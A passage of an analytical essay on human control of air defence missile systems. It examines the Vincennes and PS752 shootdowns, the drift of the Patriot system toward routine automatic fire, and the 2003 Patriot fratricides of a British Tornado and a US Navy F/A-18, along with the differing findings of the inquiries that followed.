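The head of the Guards' aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's timeline gives him 43 seconds between detecting the aircraft and firing, including 20 after he tried to call the centre. That was still very little time, but it was enough to get an answer over a working radio link. He had another chance to stop before firing the second missile, half a minute after the first. The experts thought he could probably have prevented a hit by cutting off the radar guidance that a Tor missile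 needs in flight, but he did not do so.

The crew, like the one on *Vincennes*, had reason to be afraid. Hajizadeh said the air defence network had warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". Attackers also tend to strike air defences first, so the operator could expect to be an early target.

### What Iran left unanswered

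Iran denied for three days that it had shot down the aircraft. Its civil aviation investigators then blamed a chain of errors by the operator and treated the military's wider conduct as outside their remit. When their final report appeared in March 2021, Ukraine's foreign minister called it "deceitful", according to IranWire.

The Canadian government's forensic team accepted that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and found no evidence of a planned attack. It mainly criticized Iran for not explaining why nobody stopped him. The Tor had been in the area for about six hours, and nine flights left the airport that morning before PS752, four of them after the 04:54 move. Those four should have appeared in the wrong place on the operator's screen. If he had reported any of them, his commanders should have noticed that the position he gave did not match their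 own picture.

Iran answered that the Tor had been on standby until 06:07, five minutes before take-off. If its radars were off, the earlier flights would have revealed little. The Canadian team found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert had been on standby, but could not disprove the claim.

WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) noted that the airliner's flight plan had gone to the air defence coordination centre and that the military had cleared it to leave. Iran also did not show whether anyone passed this information on to the Tor crew, or say what the other two or three people who normally crew the vehicle were doing. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked the operator's call. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely.

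Canada was not neutral, since it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. Its team also could not visit the site, question witnesses or examine the Tor's recorders. But most of its criticisms are requests for records that Iran holds, and these are valid whether or not the team's own inferences are right.

A limited radar picture may also have contributed to the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. A Buk launcher can attack a target using its own radar, but it normally works with a separate search radar and a command vehicle that give the crew a wider view. This one appears to have operated alone. Investigators have not publicly established who the crew were or what they saw, so the case is weaker evidence about how they decided to fire.

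### Equipment, crew and command

| | Iran Air 655 | PS752 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The IFF display could show a reply from a different aircraft. The large screens could not show altitude | The link to the coordination centre apparently failed. The Tor may have been unable to read civilian transponders |
| Crew | Operators misreported identity and altitude, and senior officers did not check | The crew did not align the radar. The operator misidentified the airliner and fired without approval |
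| Command | Orders labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. The task force commander had no data of his own on the aircraft | Iran kept the airport open beside missile units on high alert. Commanders did not catch the misalignment |

The failures on *Vincennes* made one another worse. Rogers had rearranged his team for the Gulf so that a trusted officer would assess the air picture for him, but that officer also had to relay reports by radio to the task force. The person in the usual air defence post had not finished qualifying for it. The petty officer who reported the descent thought this colleague was weak and took on a leading role himself. By the last minute, the captain was relying on the trusted officer, who was relying on the petty officer, and none of them checked the reports against the altitude on a console.

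The inquiry ultimately blamed nobody for this. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators had faulted one commander for not adequately verifying the information he passed to Rogers. The defense secretary wrote that an administrative censure in the case should be withdrawn.

### Did automation mislead the crews?

The evidence from *Vincennes* is mostly against automation bias as the cause. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Before Fogarty's report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaks that blamed overwrought sailors. The officer who advised Rogers said much the same about himself: "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He trusted his colleagues over a machine that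 was right, which is the reverse of automation bias.

But accurate data are of limited use if a busy crew cannot find them. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude, which was shown on a small readout he did not normally use. After visiting a mock-up of the ship's control room, Crowe himself recommended redesigning the displays to separate crucial information from the rest.

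Aegis also changed the airliner's track number, from 4474 to 4131, to match the one *Sides* was using. Three minutes later, a British warship's data link attached the old number to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. One operator on *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 and 450 knots that two crew members later remembered for the airliner. Fogarty found that the data link had not mixed up the two tracks. A person could still have mixed them up, but there is no evidence that the petty officer who reported the descent did.

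In Tehran the display was wrong, and the operator apparently believed it. Iran attributes the error to a person's failure to set up the equipment. The faulty display explains only part of the case, because procedure also required the operator to get approval from people with better information, and he fired without it.

### Is a human decision a safeguard?

Both cases show that human control can fail completely. Rogers and the Tor's operator could each have held their fire, but they lacked the other things that meaningful human control requires, above all a correct picture of the situation and time to question it.

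An automatic rule might have spared Iran Air 655. The rule that *Vincennes* was using to label fast, high tracks as assumed enemies applied only at speeds of 1,150 knots or more, three times the airliner's speed. A rule that limited automatic fire to low, fast aircraft that did not answer an IFF challenge would also have excluded the airliner. But machines do not necessarily decide better in general. The same rule would have let through a suicide pilot imitating an airliner, a threat Rogers had orders to take seriously, and a misaligned Tor on automatic would have started from the same false bearing as its operator.

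Human judgement also did some good on *Vincennes*. Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. An officer suggested that the aircraft was commercial. The delay gained a little over a minute, but nobody used it to check the altitude readout or ask the crew of *Sides* what they could see.

Requiring a second person's approval would not necessarily have helped. The task force commander approved the attack on Iran Air 655, on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but he knew only what the crew of *Vincennes* told him. In Tehran, the coordination centre could have offered a real check because it had access to civilian flight data. Iran's procedures required the operator to wait for the centre's approval, but the Tor could evidently launch without it. A technical lock would have enforced the rule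 but left the crew defenceless whenever the link failed, including during a real attack.

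## How Patriot's automatic mode became normal practice

The captain of the *Vincennes* and the Tor operator in Tehran each decided to fire, but crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system could leave that decision to a computer. Although the Army told crews not to do this when Patriot entered service in January 1984, it was routine by the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. There was a good reason to use automatic mode, since ballistic missiles can arrive too fast for people to handle each one. But the Army also used it in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and gave crews less training and experience in supervising it.

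### Inside a Patriot battalion

A Patriot battalion normally has a command post and six batteries. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), each battery has a radar, a control station and up to eight launchers with four missiles apiece, so a full battalion can have 192 missiles ready to fire.

The radar's flat antenna steers its beam electronically instead of rotating, and the crew points it towards the most likely direction of attack. During a battle, the battery's crew sits in the control station, a shelter on the back of a truck, and nobody works at the radar or the launchers. An officer and an enlisted operator each have a console, and a third soldier runs the radios. The person at one console starts and monitors engagements, while the person at the other has to make sure that the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft.

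The command post has similar consoles but no radar. It receives tracks from all the batteries over a data link, so its staff have a wider picture. They can order a battery to attack. If jamming cuts the link, the batteries can still exchange tracks with one another.

### From search to launch

Before a battle, soldiers load the computers with data such as the places to defend and the criteria for identifying targets. An engagement then goes through six steps:

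1. The radar searches its sector. Once it can follow an object steadily, the battery's computer reports the track to the command post.
2. The computer labels the object, for example as friendly, unknown or hostile, unless the crew has set identification to manual.
3. The computer ranks the threats and lists the most serious in a "to-be-engaged queue" on both consoles.
4. An operator or the computer picks a target from the queue and orders the launch.
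5. The computer sends guidance data to the missile, the launcher fires it, and the radar steers it. Near the target, the missile picks up radar energy reflected from it and relays the measurements to the ground, where the computer corrects the aim.
6. The battery assesses whether the missile destroyed the target.

The two firing modes differ at the fourth step. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to select each target, usually the one at the top of the queue, and press a button marked "engage". An order from the command post appears as an alert, and the operator still has to acknowledge it and press the same button.

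In automatic mode, the computer works through the queue by itself. If it cannot attack the first target immediately, it may attack the next. The crew can override it or attack a different target by hand. The crew can also stop missiles already in flight by switching off the radar's transmissions, which destroys the missiles but leaves the battery unable to search for or track anything else.

Semi-automatic mode is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the operator chooses from a queue of targets that the computer has already identified and ranked. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) called this "perfunctory participation" and compared the operator's keystrokes to log book entries, which people can make without thinking about what they mean. The mode still has a clear advantage, because a confused or distracted crew does not fire by default.

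### Logic borrowed from Safeguard

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once people had given permission to start, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle.

That design was reasonable for Safeguard because very little besides warheads flies at the edge of space, and letting a nuclear warhead through could do far more harm than firing at a false track. According to Hawley, the Army included the automatic mode in Patriot because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

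Patriot, however, fires into lower airspace, which it shares with friendly fighters, helicopters and airliners. Hawley describes its automatic logic as "brittle" there, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. For example, fixed criteria can misclassify a friendly jet that is diving towards its base with a broken IFF set.

Even a rare error matters in crowded airspace. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. If friendly pilots fly 1,000 sorties a day past a battery in automatic mode, the battery will produce a false target about once every ten days. This error would not occur at the edge of space, where there are no friendly flights.

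The mode was also mostly all or nothing, whereas an Aegis captain could limit automatic fire to certain tracks and sectors.

Some people in the Army had nevertheless wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. Hawley worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service, but his early work supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The first guidance to units followed this advice. Three years later, the 1987 manual let operators select either mode according to their unit's standing procedures. Those procedures may well have ruled out automatic mode, but commanders could change them.

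### Scuds and the case for automatic fire

The Army bought Patriot mainly to shoot down aircraft. Upgrades starting in 1988 gave it a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles. During the Gulf War in early 1991, crews switched it to automatic mode to use it against Iraqi Scuds.

Crews needed the speed of automatic mode. In the earlier example of a ballistic missile attack, a battery had 19 seconds to decide whether to fire. In semi-automatic mode, an operator would have to find the track, judge it and press the button in that time. If four missiles arrived together, there would be less than five seconds for each. Hawley criticises the automatic mode but accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. He adds that a crew can also fail by trusting the computer too little and interfering when they should let it act on its own.

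A real Scud is also a fairly clear target, because it falls much faster and more steeply than an aircraft normally flies. The crew's judgement therefore adds little to the decision to fire at one. The danger is that in automatic mode the computer also fires at tracks it has wrongly labelled as missiles.

The number of Scuds that Patriot stopped is disputed. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a congressional committee in April 1992 that optical evidence pointed to high miss rates, and he later challenged the Army's own study of the missile's effectiveness. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) still treated the Gulf War as a dramatic demonstration of Patriot's success, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) referred only to a "seeming success".

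The Army's belief in that success made it trust the automatic mode more. But even a perfect record against Scuds would not have shown that Patriot could reliably avoid firing on friendly aircraft, and there were signs that it could not. Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, in which the automatic mode had misclassified or misidentified tracks. No battery shot down a friendly aircraft, and the Army kept using the automatic mode.

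That clean record was weak evidence of safety, because a force that averages one such accident per war will still get through more than a third of its wars without one. The near misses were more informative, because they showed that the computer was making the kind of error that could kill a pilot.

After 1991, the Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles. Its *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) called them "perhaps the most alarming air threat" outside the Cold War theatres, and planned to deploy Patriot early wherever they threatened American forces. But the same battalions still had to defend against aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. They therefore had to be ready for ballistic missile attacks, which required automation, while operating in the airspace where automation was least reliable. Crews could have returned to semi-automatic mode between attacks, but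 a ballistic missile might then have arrived before they switched back.

### The warnings

In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command systems at Fort Bliss in Texas, home of the Army's air defence school. He told the people who developed Patriot and its training that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble. When these conversations had no effect, he made his case in an unpublished paper, the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, but the Army did not act on it.

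In the published version, Hawley and colleagues argue that operators who mostly watch a machine lose track of the situation, become slower to step in when something goes wrong, and lose some of their manual skill. After a long run of good results, they can also come to believe that checking is unnecessary. Operators of automated systems therefore often need more training, although buyers tend to expect them to need less.

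Hawley recalls that a warrant officer who helped investigate the 2003 shootdowns later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in that war. The version of the paper that Hawley published in 2005 draws on much later research, so it is unclear how much of it the Army could have read in 1992.

Hawley's 1994 report is firmer evidence, because it describes work he finished in September 1993. He had already identified the loss of awareness and the decay of skills as the two main dangers. He complained that developers still thought of operators as manual controllers with more complicated equipment.

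As an alternative to the all-or-nothing mode, the report also proposed that operators divide the work with the computer and change the division as the battle developed. They could, for example, identify some or all of the tracks themselves and let the computer attack those they had found hostile. Hawley warned that operators might lose track of which mode the system was in, and he wanted to test the idea on a simulator before anyone built it into a weapon. The contract's funding ran out before his team could finish the simulator.

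The Army also had evidence from operational tests, in which Patriot repeatedly misclassified tracks. Hawley found in 2007 that developers had not fully corrected the fault in later software, and that training and operating procedures did not account for it. The developers assumed that crews would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

For the same review, Hawley went through some 20 years of assessments from MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The assessors had concentrated on controls and displays, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. They did not ask whether operators could still supervise a system that now performed most tasks itself. When tests did reveal human errors, officials often dismissed them as training problems to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. None of the documents mentioned the *Vincennes*.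 Hawley blamed his own profession as well as the developers and testers.

### Less experience, more trust

A crew supervising an automatic weapon needs to know when to doubt it. But after 1991 the Army reduced Patriot crews' experience and training, according to Hawley, who gives no figures. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts at the control stations and battalion command posts, where they would have to judge whether a track was real.

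The training that remained was mostly drill. Units taught soldiers to fight an air battle much as they taught them to pack up and set up the equipment, by repeating fixed routines, and evaluators tested them on those routines. A crew could pass every test and consider itself ready for combat without ever having worked through a confusing case in which the computer was wrong. The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns made a criticism similar to Hawley's.

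Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent on a system like Patriot. The Army's personnel system made it difficult to keep them in one job for that long.

Patriot units had a culture that Hawley summarised as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The first two habits made sense against Scuds, which left little time for discussion, but they also gave crews less chance to notice that a supposed missile was behaving like an aircraft. Crews that knew less had to rely more on the computer, and because the computer seemed to work, expertise looked less necessary. Hawley concluded that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

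The official requirement for "positive human control" did not prevent Patriot's automatic mode from becoming normal practice. Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and that developers and commanders considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the control station.

Developers and users had "edged into" this position "by degrees", as Hawley put it in 2007. With each upgrade the computer did more, and the crew's job moved further from operating the weapon to supervising it, while training, staffing and procedures stayed much as they were. In his later account, the Army chose to rely on automatic mode after the Gulf War, which sounds more deliberate, but both descriptions can be true. The Army never seems to have decided that its crews should lose the ability to supervise that mode. They lost it through many smaller decisions about software, tests and postings,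 made by people who were each responsible for only part of the system. In March 2003 Patriot crews went to war in Iraq with this equipment and training, and shot down two friendly aircraft.

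## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and what the inquiries found

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and an American F/A-18 ten days later, killing all three men aboard the two aircraft. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. At least five inquiries in Britain and the United States examined these incidents and reached different conclusions about the causes.

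The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, wrote that Patriot's job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. The Army had not sent Patriot to shoot at aircraft, so a crew that obeyed its orders could fire at a coalition aircraft only after a person or a computer had mistaken it for a missile. The United States deployed up to 40 batteries, and four allies deployed another 22. Over 30 days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

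### The Tornado over Kuwait

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry. ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (23:48 GMT on 22 March, the date some accounts give), the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no answer. The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, instantly killing Main and his navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

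The mistake began with the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. Patriot identifies missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a response to IFF challenges. The programmed criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have carried some risk, since Iraq might have had an unknown missile, but it fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition forces on the ground, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

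An encrypted IFF reply, known as Mode 4, would have stopped the Patriot system from labelling the Tornado a missile. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before take-off, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home with a broken IFF set, but Main and Williams had no reason to use them. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have stopped replies in both modes.

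The battery had gone into action while its communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters. The crew therefore knew little about the airspace beyond what its own radar detected. The board thought that with more information, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set. The poor connection may also explain why the battery had no Mode 1 codes.

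In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) examined the accident for missing controls at every level of command. McCarthy starts from the premise that forces cannot keep friendly aircraft out of Patriot range and still fight the war, so crews need a second way to identify an aircraft when the first fails. The crew in this accident depended entirely on the Mode 4 reply.

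The crew had about one minute to decide, longer than the Tor operator near Tehran had. If it had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system. This crew's training had covered generic threats, with little on false alarms or on the weapons Iraq actually had. The crew also had so little outside information that it had few grounds for doubting the symbol, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

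It is unclear whether a person or the computer ordered the launch. The RAF board described a crew that decided and fired, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but the ministry did not publish which mode was in use. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". In either mode, the rules of engagement allowed even an isolated battery to fire in self-defence at a track labelled as an anti-radiation missile. The RAF board judged these rules not robust enough to protect a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

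The return procedures also took aircraft past the battery. The board noted that the Tornado might have flown a different route home if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriots were and how far their missiles could reach. Government Executive's early account, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), reported that the Tornado had re-entered Kuwait outside a zone reserved for friendly aircraft, but the board found that it had followed the published speeds and heights. Andrew Walker, the coroner at the Oxford inquest, called the deaths "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). He criticised the decision to put an isolated battery so close to a busy flight path.

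The distance between the aircraft and the battery is uncertain. The Times put it at 16 miles, or one minute's flying time. That implies a speed of nearly 1,000 miles an hour, far too fast for a jet coming in to land. BBC News gave 16 miles as the distance to the air base, which is more plausible.

### The F-16 near Najaf

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a statement that Fox News carried from US Central Command, which ran the war. The Tornado crew had died because soldiers at a Patriot battery feared a missile of this type, but the only one that published accounts describe hitting a Patriot radar was the one fired by the F-16.

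How close the battery came to firing is disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes it locking on in preparation for a launch. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while it took cover, and that the radar had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. If so, the system was only nominally supervised, since nobody was at the consoles to stop a launch. The magazine did not name a source for this. In Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), an unnamed defence official gave a different explanation for the lack of casualties, saying that the radar stood some distance from the main battery. Both explanations could be true, since Patriot crews do not work at the radar.

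The Defense Science Board wrote that the F-16 pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. By then, pilots had reason to fear American batteries too. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews who had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and frantically call radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, described the dangers over Iraq in his last e-mail home. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns.

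### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch, as Hawley put it in 2017. They left the batteries in automatic mode rather than switching them to semi-automatic, presumably because ballistic missiles allow so little time, but told crews to put the launchers on standby. The computer kept identifying and ranking tracks, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

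| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator presses "engage" |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch at a qualifying track unless an operator intervenes |

The standby measure gave people back a veto, but it depended on everyone remembering which mode the battery was in. In semi-automatic mode, a person still has to press a button to fire after the launchers are brought to ready. In automatic mode, bringing them to ready causes a launch if a hostile track is already in the queue. The same order could therefore prepare the launchers or fire them, depending on a setting at the battery that the person giving the order might not be able to see. Commanders introduced the measure within days, in the middle of a war, and there is no public sign that anyone tested it first.

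### The F/A-18 near Karbala

On 2 April White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala in central Iraq, flying back to the *Kitty Hawk*. According to Central Command's summary of its investigation, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at one Patriot battery mistakenly reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, operators at another battery, closer to the front, also thought they detected a missile and decided it was heading for them and the troops they were defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

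The command post then ordered the threatened battery "to launch status", and two interceptors took off, according to the summary excerpt in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. White radioed that he had seen two launches, his father later told reporters, and tried to evade the missiles. They destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. The other pilot returned safely.

Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status but did not explain how. According to Hawley, the tactical director, who was running the air battle from the command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired from the first available launcher. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure.

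Other accounts differ on the order and the safeguard. The Washington Post reported that the command post had ordered the launch of two missiles. In a 2011 article for Armed Forces Journal, Hawley wrote that some units adopted the standby practice after "the OIF fratricides" (OIF was the American name for the invasion). If he meant after both shootdowns, the practice could not have contributed to White's death. His later version fits better with Central Command's wording, because a battery would not have needed an order to reach launch status if its launchers were already there.

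It is also unclear what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that operators at both batteries and the command post had mistaken White's jet for a missile. In 2007 Hawley likewise wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18. Ten years later he said instead that radar interference had produced a false missile track where there was no object. The battery had fired the new PAC-3 interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found no missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

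Theodore Postol, the physicist who had challenged the Army's claims about Patriot in 1991, proposed much the same in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He suspected that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals, and that their computers had turned the signals into false targets and matched these with real aircraft. He also said that interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the friendly jets, as one would expect if the track and the aircraft were in different places. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told the magazine that the Army had never planned or trained to operate so many Patriots so close together.

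Crews had seen such tracks before. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who accompanied Patriot units, told CBS News that operators kept seeing incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist, as well as American aircraft labelled as missiles. CBS also quoted an Army report that described the problem at various Patriot sites.

If interference caused the track, the agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed. Suppose each radar produces a false missile once in every 1,000 tracks. If the errors are independent, both radars will be wrong about the same track only once in a million. But if the radars interfere with each other, one fault can appear on both sets of screens. The second report then adds little evidence, though it would have looked like confirmation to the people in the command post.

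After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the war, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

### Counting the engagements

US units carried out 11 Patriot engagements in the war, by Hawley's 2007 count. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Fratricides, or attacks on one's own or allied forces, made up 18 per cent of the total. Hawley counted all nine missile engagements as successes, while the Defense Science Board was sure of eight and judged the ninth a probable success. According to the Arms Control Association, the PAC-3 made two of the nine kills and also shot down the F/A-18.

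Some published figures differ. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) cites a report by the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that Patriots attacked friendly targets in three of 12 uses. Those three probably include the F-16, which a battery tracked but did not fire at. NBC News cited Central Command officials who said that Patriots had downed at least ten of 17 missiles fired at Kuwait. The officials may have included shots by allied batteries, which Hawley's count leaves out.

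The 18 per cent figure shows how often a Patriot launch was a mistake, but it is a poor measure of the danger to any one pilot. Batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000 sorties. The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriots had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the fratricide rate would have been about 2 per cent, but pilots would have been no safer. The Defense Science Board preferred to count opportunities for error. With some 60 batteries and so many flights, friendly aircraft may have appeared on Patriot radars millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to occur.

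### What each inquiry blamed

| Inquiry | Main causes | Main recommendations | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF board (Tornado) | Eight factors, five of them to do with Patriot | Research into Tornado IFF faults, closer coordination of airspace | Summary with five of the 12 recommendations |
| US Central Command (both shootdowns) | Tornado: failed IFF. F/A-18: errors at two batteries and the command post | None in the published findings | News release and summary |
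| Army board (both shootdowns) | Training by rote, "blind faith in technology" | More expert crews, a reprimand for the tactical director | Extracts quoted by Hawley from classified reports |
| Defense Science Board (Patriot in the war) | Unreliable Mode 4, poor sharing of information, largely automatic operation | Repair of Mode 4, safe return corridors, more operator control | Summary of a classified report |
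| Army Research Laboratory (both shootdowns) | Automation that neglected the operator's role, over-reliance on it by crews | Effective human control, more expert crews | Several technical reports |

Central Command gave the narrowest explanation of the Tornado shootdown. It attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF set and found that the Patriot crew was not negligent and had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have saved the aircraft, but counted the fault as one of eight factors. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

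The RAF board's view is more convincing, because IFF failures were no surprise. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. According to a July 2003 Army lessons-learned briefing covered by Government Executive, aircraft transponders had sometimes jammed in exercises because they received too many challenges at once. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, silence is poor evidence that a track is a missile, yet it counted as evidence under Patriot's criteria.

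The RAF board called the Tornado battery's crew "fully trained", the coroner called it inadequately trained, and The Times described it as inexperienced. All three may be right, because a crew can meet an official standard that is too low. The Army's own board thought the standard was too low, and wrote that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. The lessons-learned briefing suggested why. For 12 years the Army had trained the officers who control Patriot engagements to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and their ability to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

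Investigators disagreed openly about whether to discipline the tactical director who ordered the launchers to ready. The Army board recommended a reprimand because it believed he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the engagement. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought a reprimand unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias. The timing supports Hawley, because if the missiles reached White less than ten seconds after White saw them take off, the director had about that long to realise that his order had caused a launch and that the track was false. The director had a better chance to prevent the shootdown before he gave the order, when he could have asked which mode the batteries were in.

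The Army Research Laboratory looked further back than the other investigators. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, had asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than another dissection of them. Hawley's team at the laboratory spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

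The team blamed what it called undisciplined automation. Developers had automated one function after another without working out what this left for operators to do, or whether people could do it. Crews then relied too heavily on the system, a tendency that psychologists have studied in many other settings. The team recommended more expert crews and a redesigned operator role in which soldiers rather than the computer would make the final decision to fire. This diagnosis fits both shootdowns, but it is general enough to have fitted almost any Patriot accident. It is more credible than most after-the-fact explanations because Hawley had given similar warnings before the war.

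The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. According to unclassified extracts in Hawley's 2007 report, the board called for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". But it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic design, and expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time. Its public summary does not explain how a crew could keep more control over each launch in those conditions.

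The Army's lessons-learned briefing contained a firmer instruction, to make every effort to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice against automatic mode, but it may have meant batteries operating apart from their battalion, which is how the RAF board used "autonomous". If so, the remedy would be better radios, and the firing mode would not need to change.

The board criticised Patriot's classification criteria and rules of engagement, but none of the RAF recommendations that the Ministry of Defence published would tighten either. Changing them was up to the US Army, and the board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did. The head of RAF Strike Command added measures that Britain could carry out itself, including an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

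Central Command took 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18 shootdown, which did not explain why the operators had seen a missile. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions neither interference nor the standby launchers, and cautions that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. When MIT Technology Review asked, the Army would not go beyond its official reports. A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, quoted the board's finding that two of the three main shortfalls extended beyond Patriot. He did not mention the third, which concerned Patriot's own software, displays and operating philosophy.

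The public explanation of the missile launch against the F/A-18 depends largely on Hawley. His team had access to inquiry documents that are not public, but he did not publish his account of the order to ready the launchers until 2017, in what he called a "mostly personal story".

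## Why operators defer to automated systems

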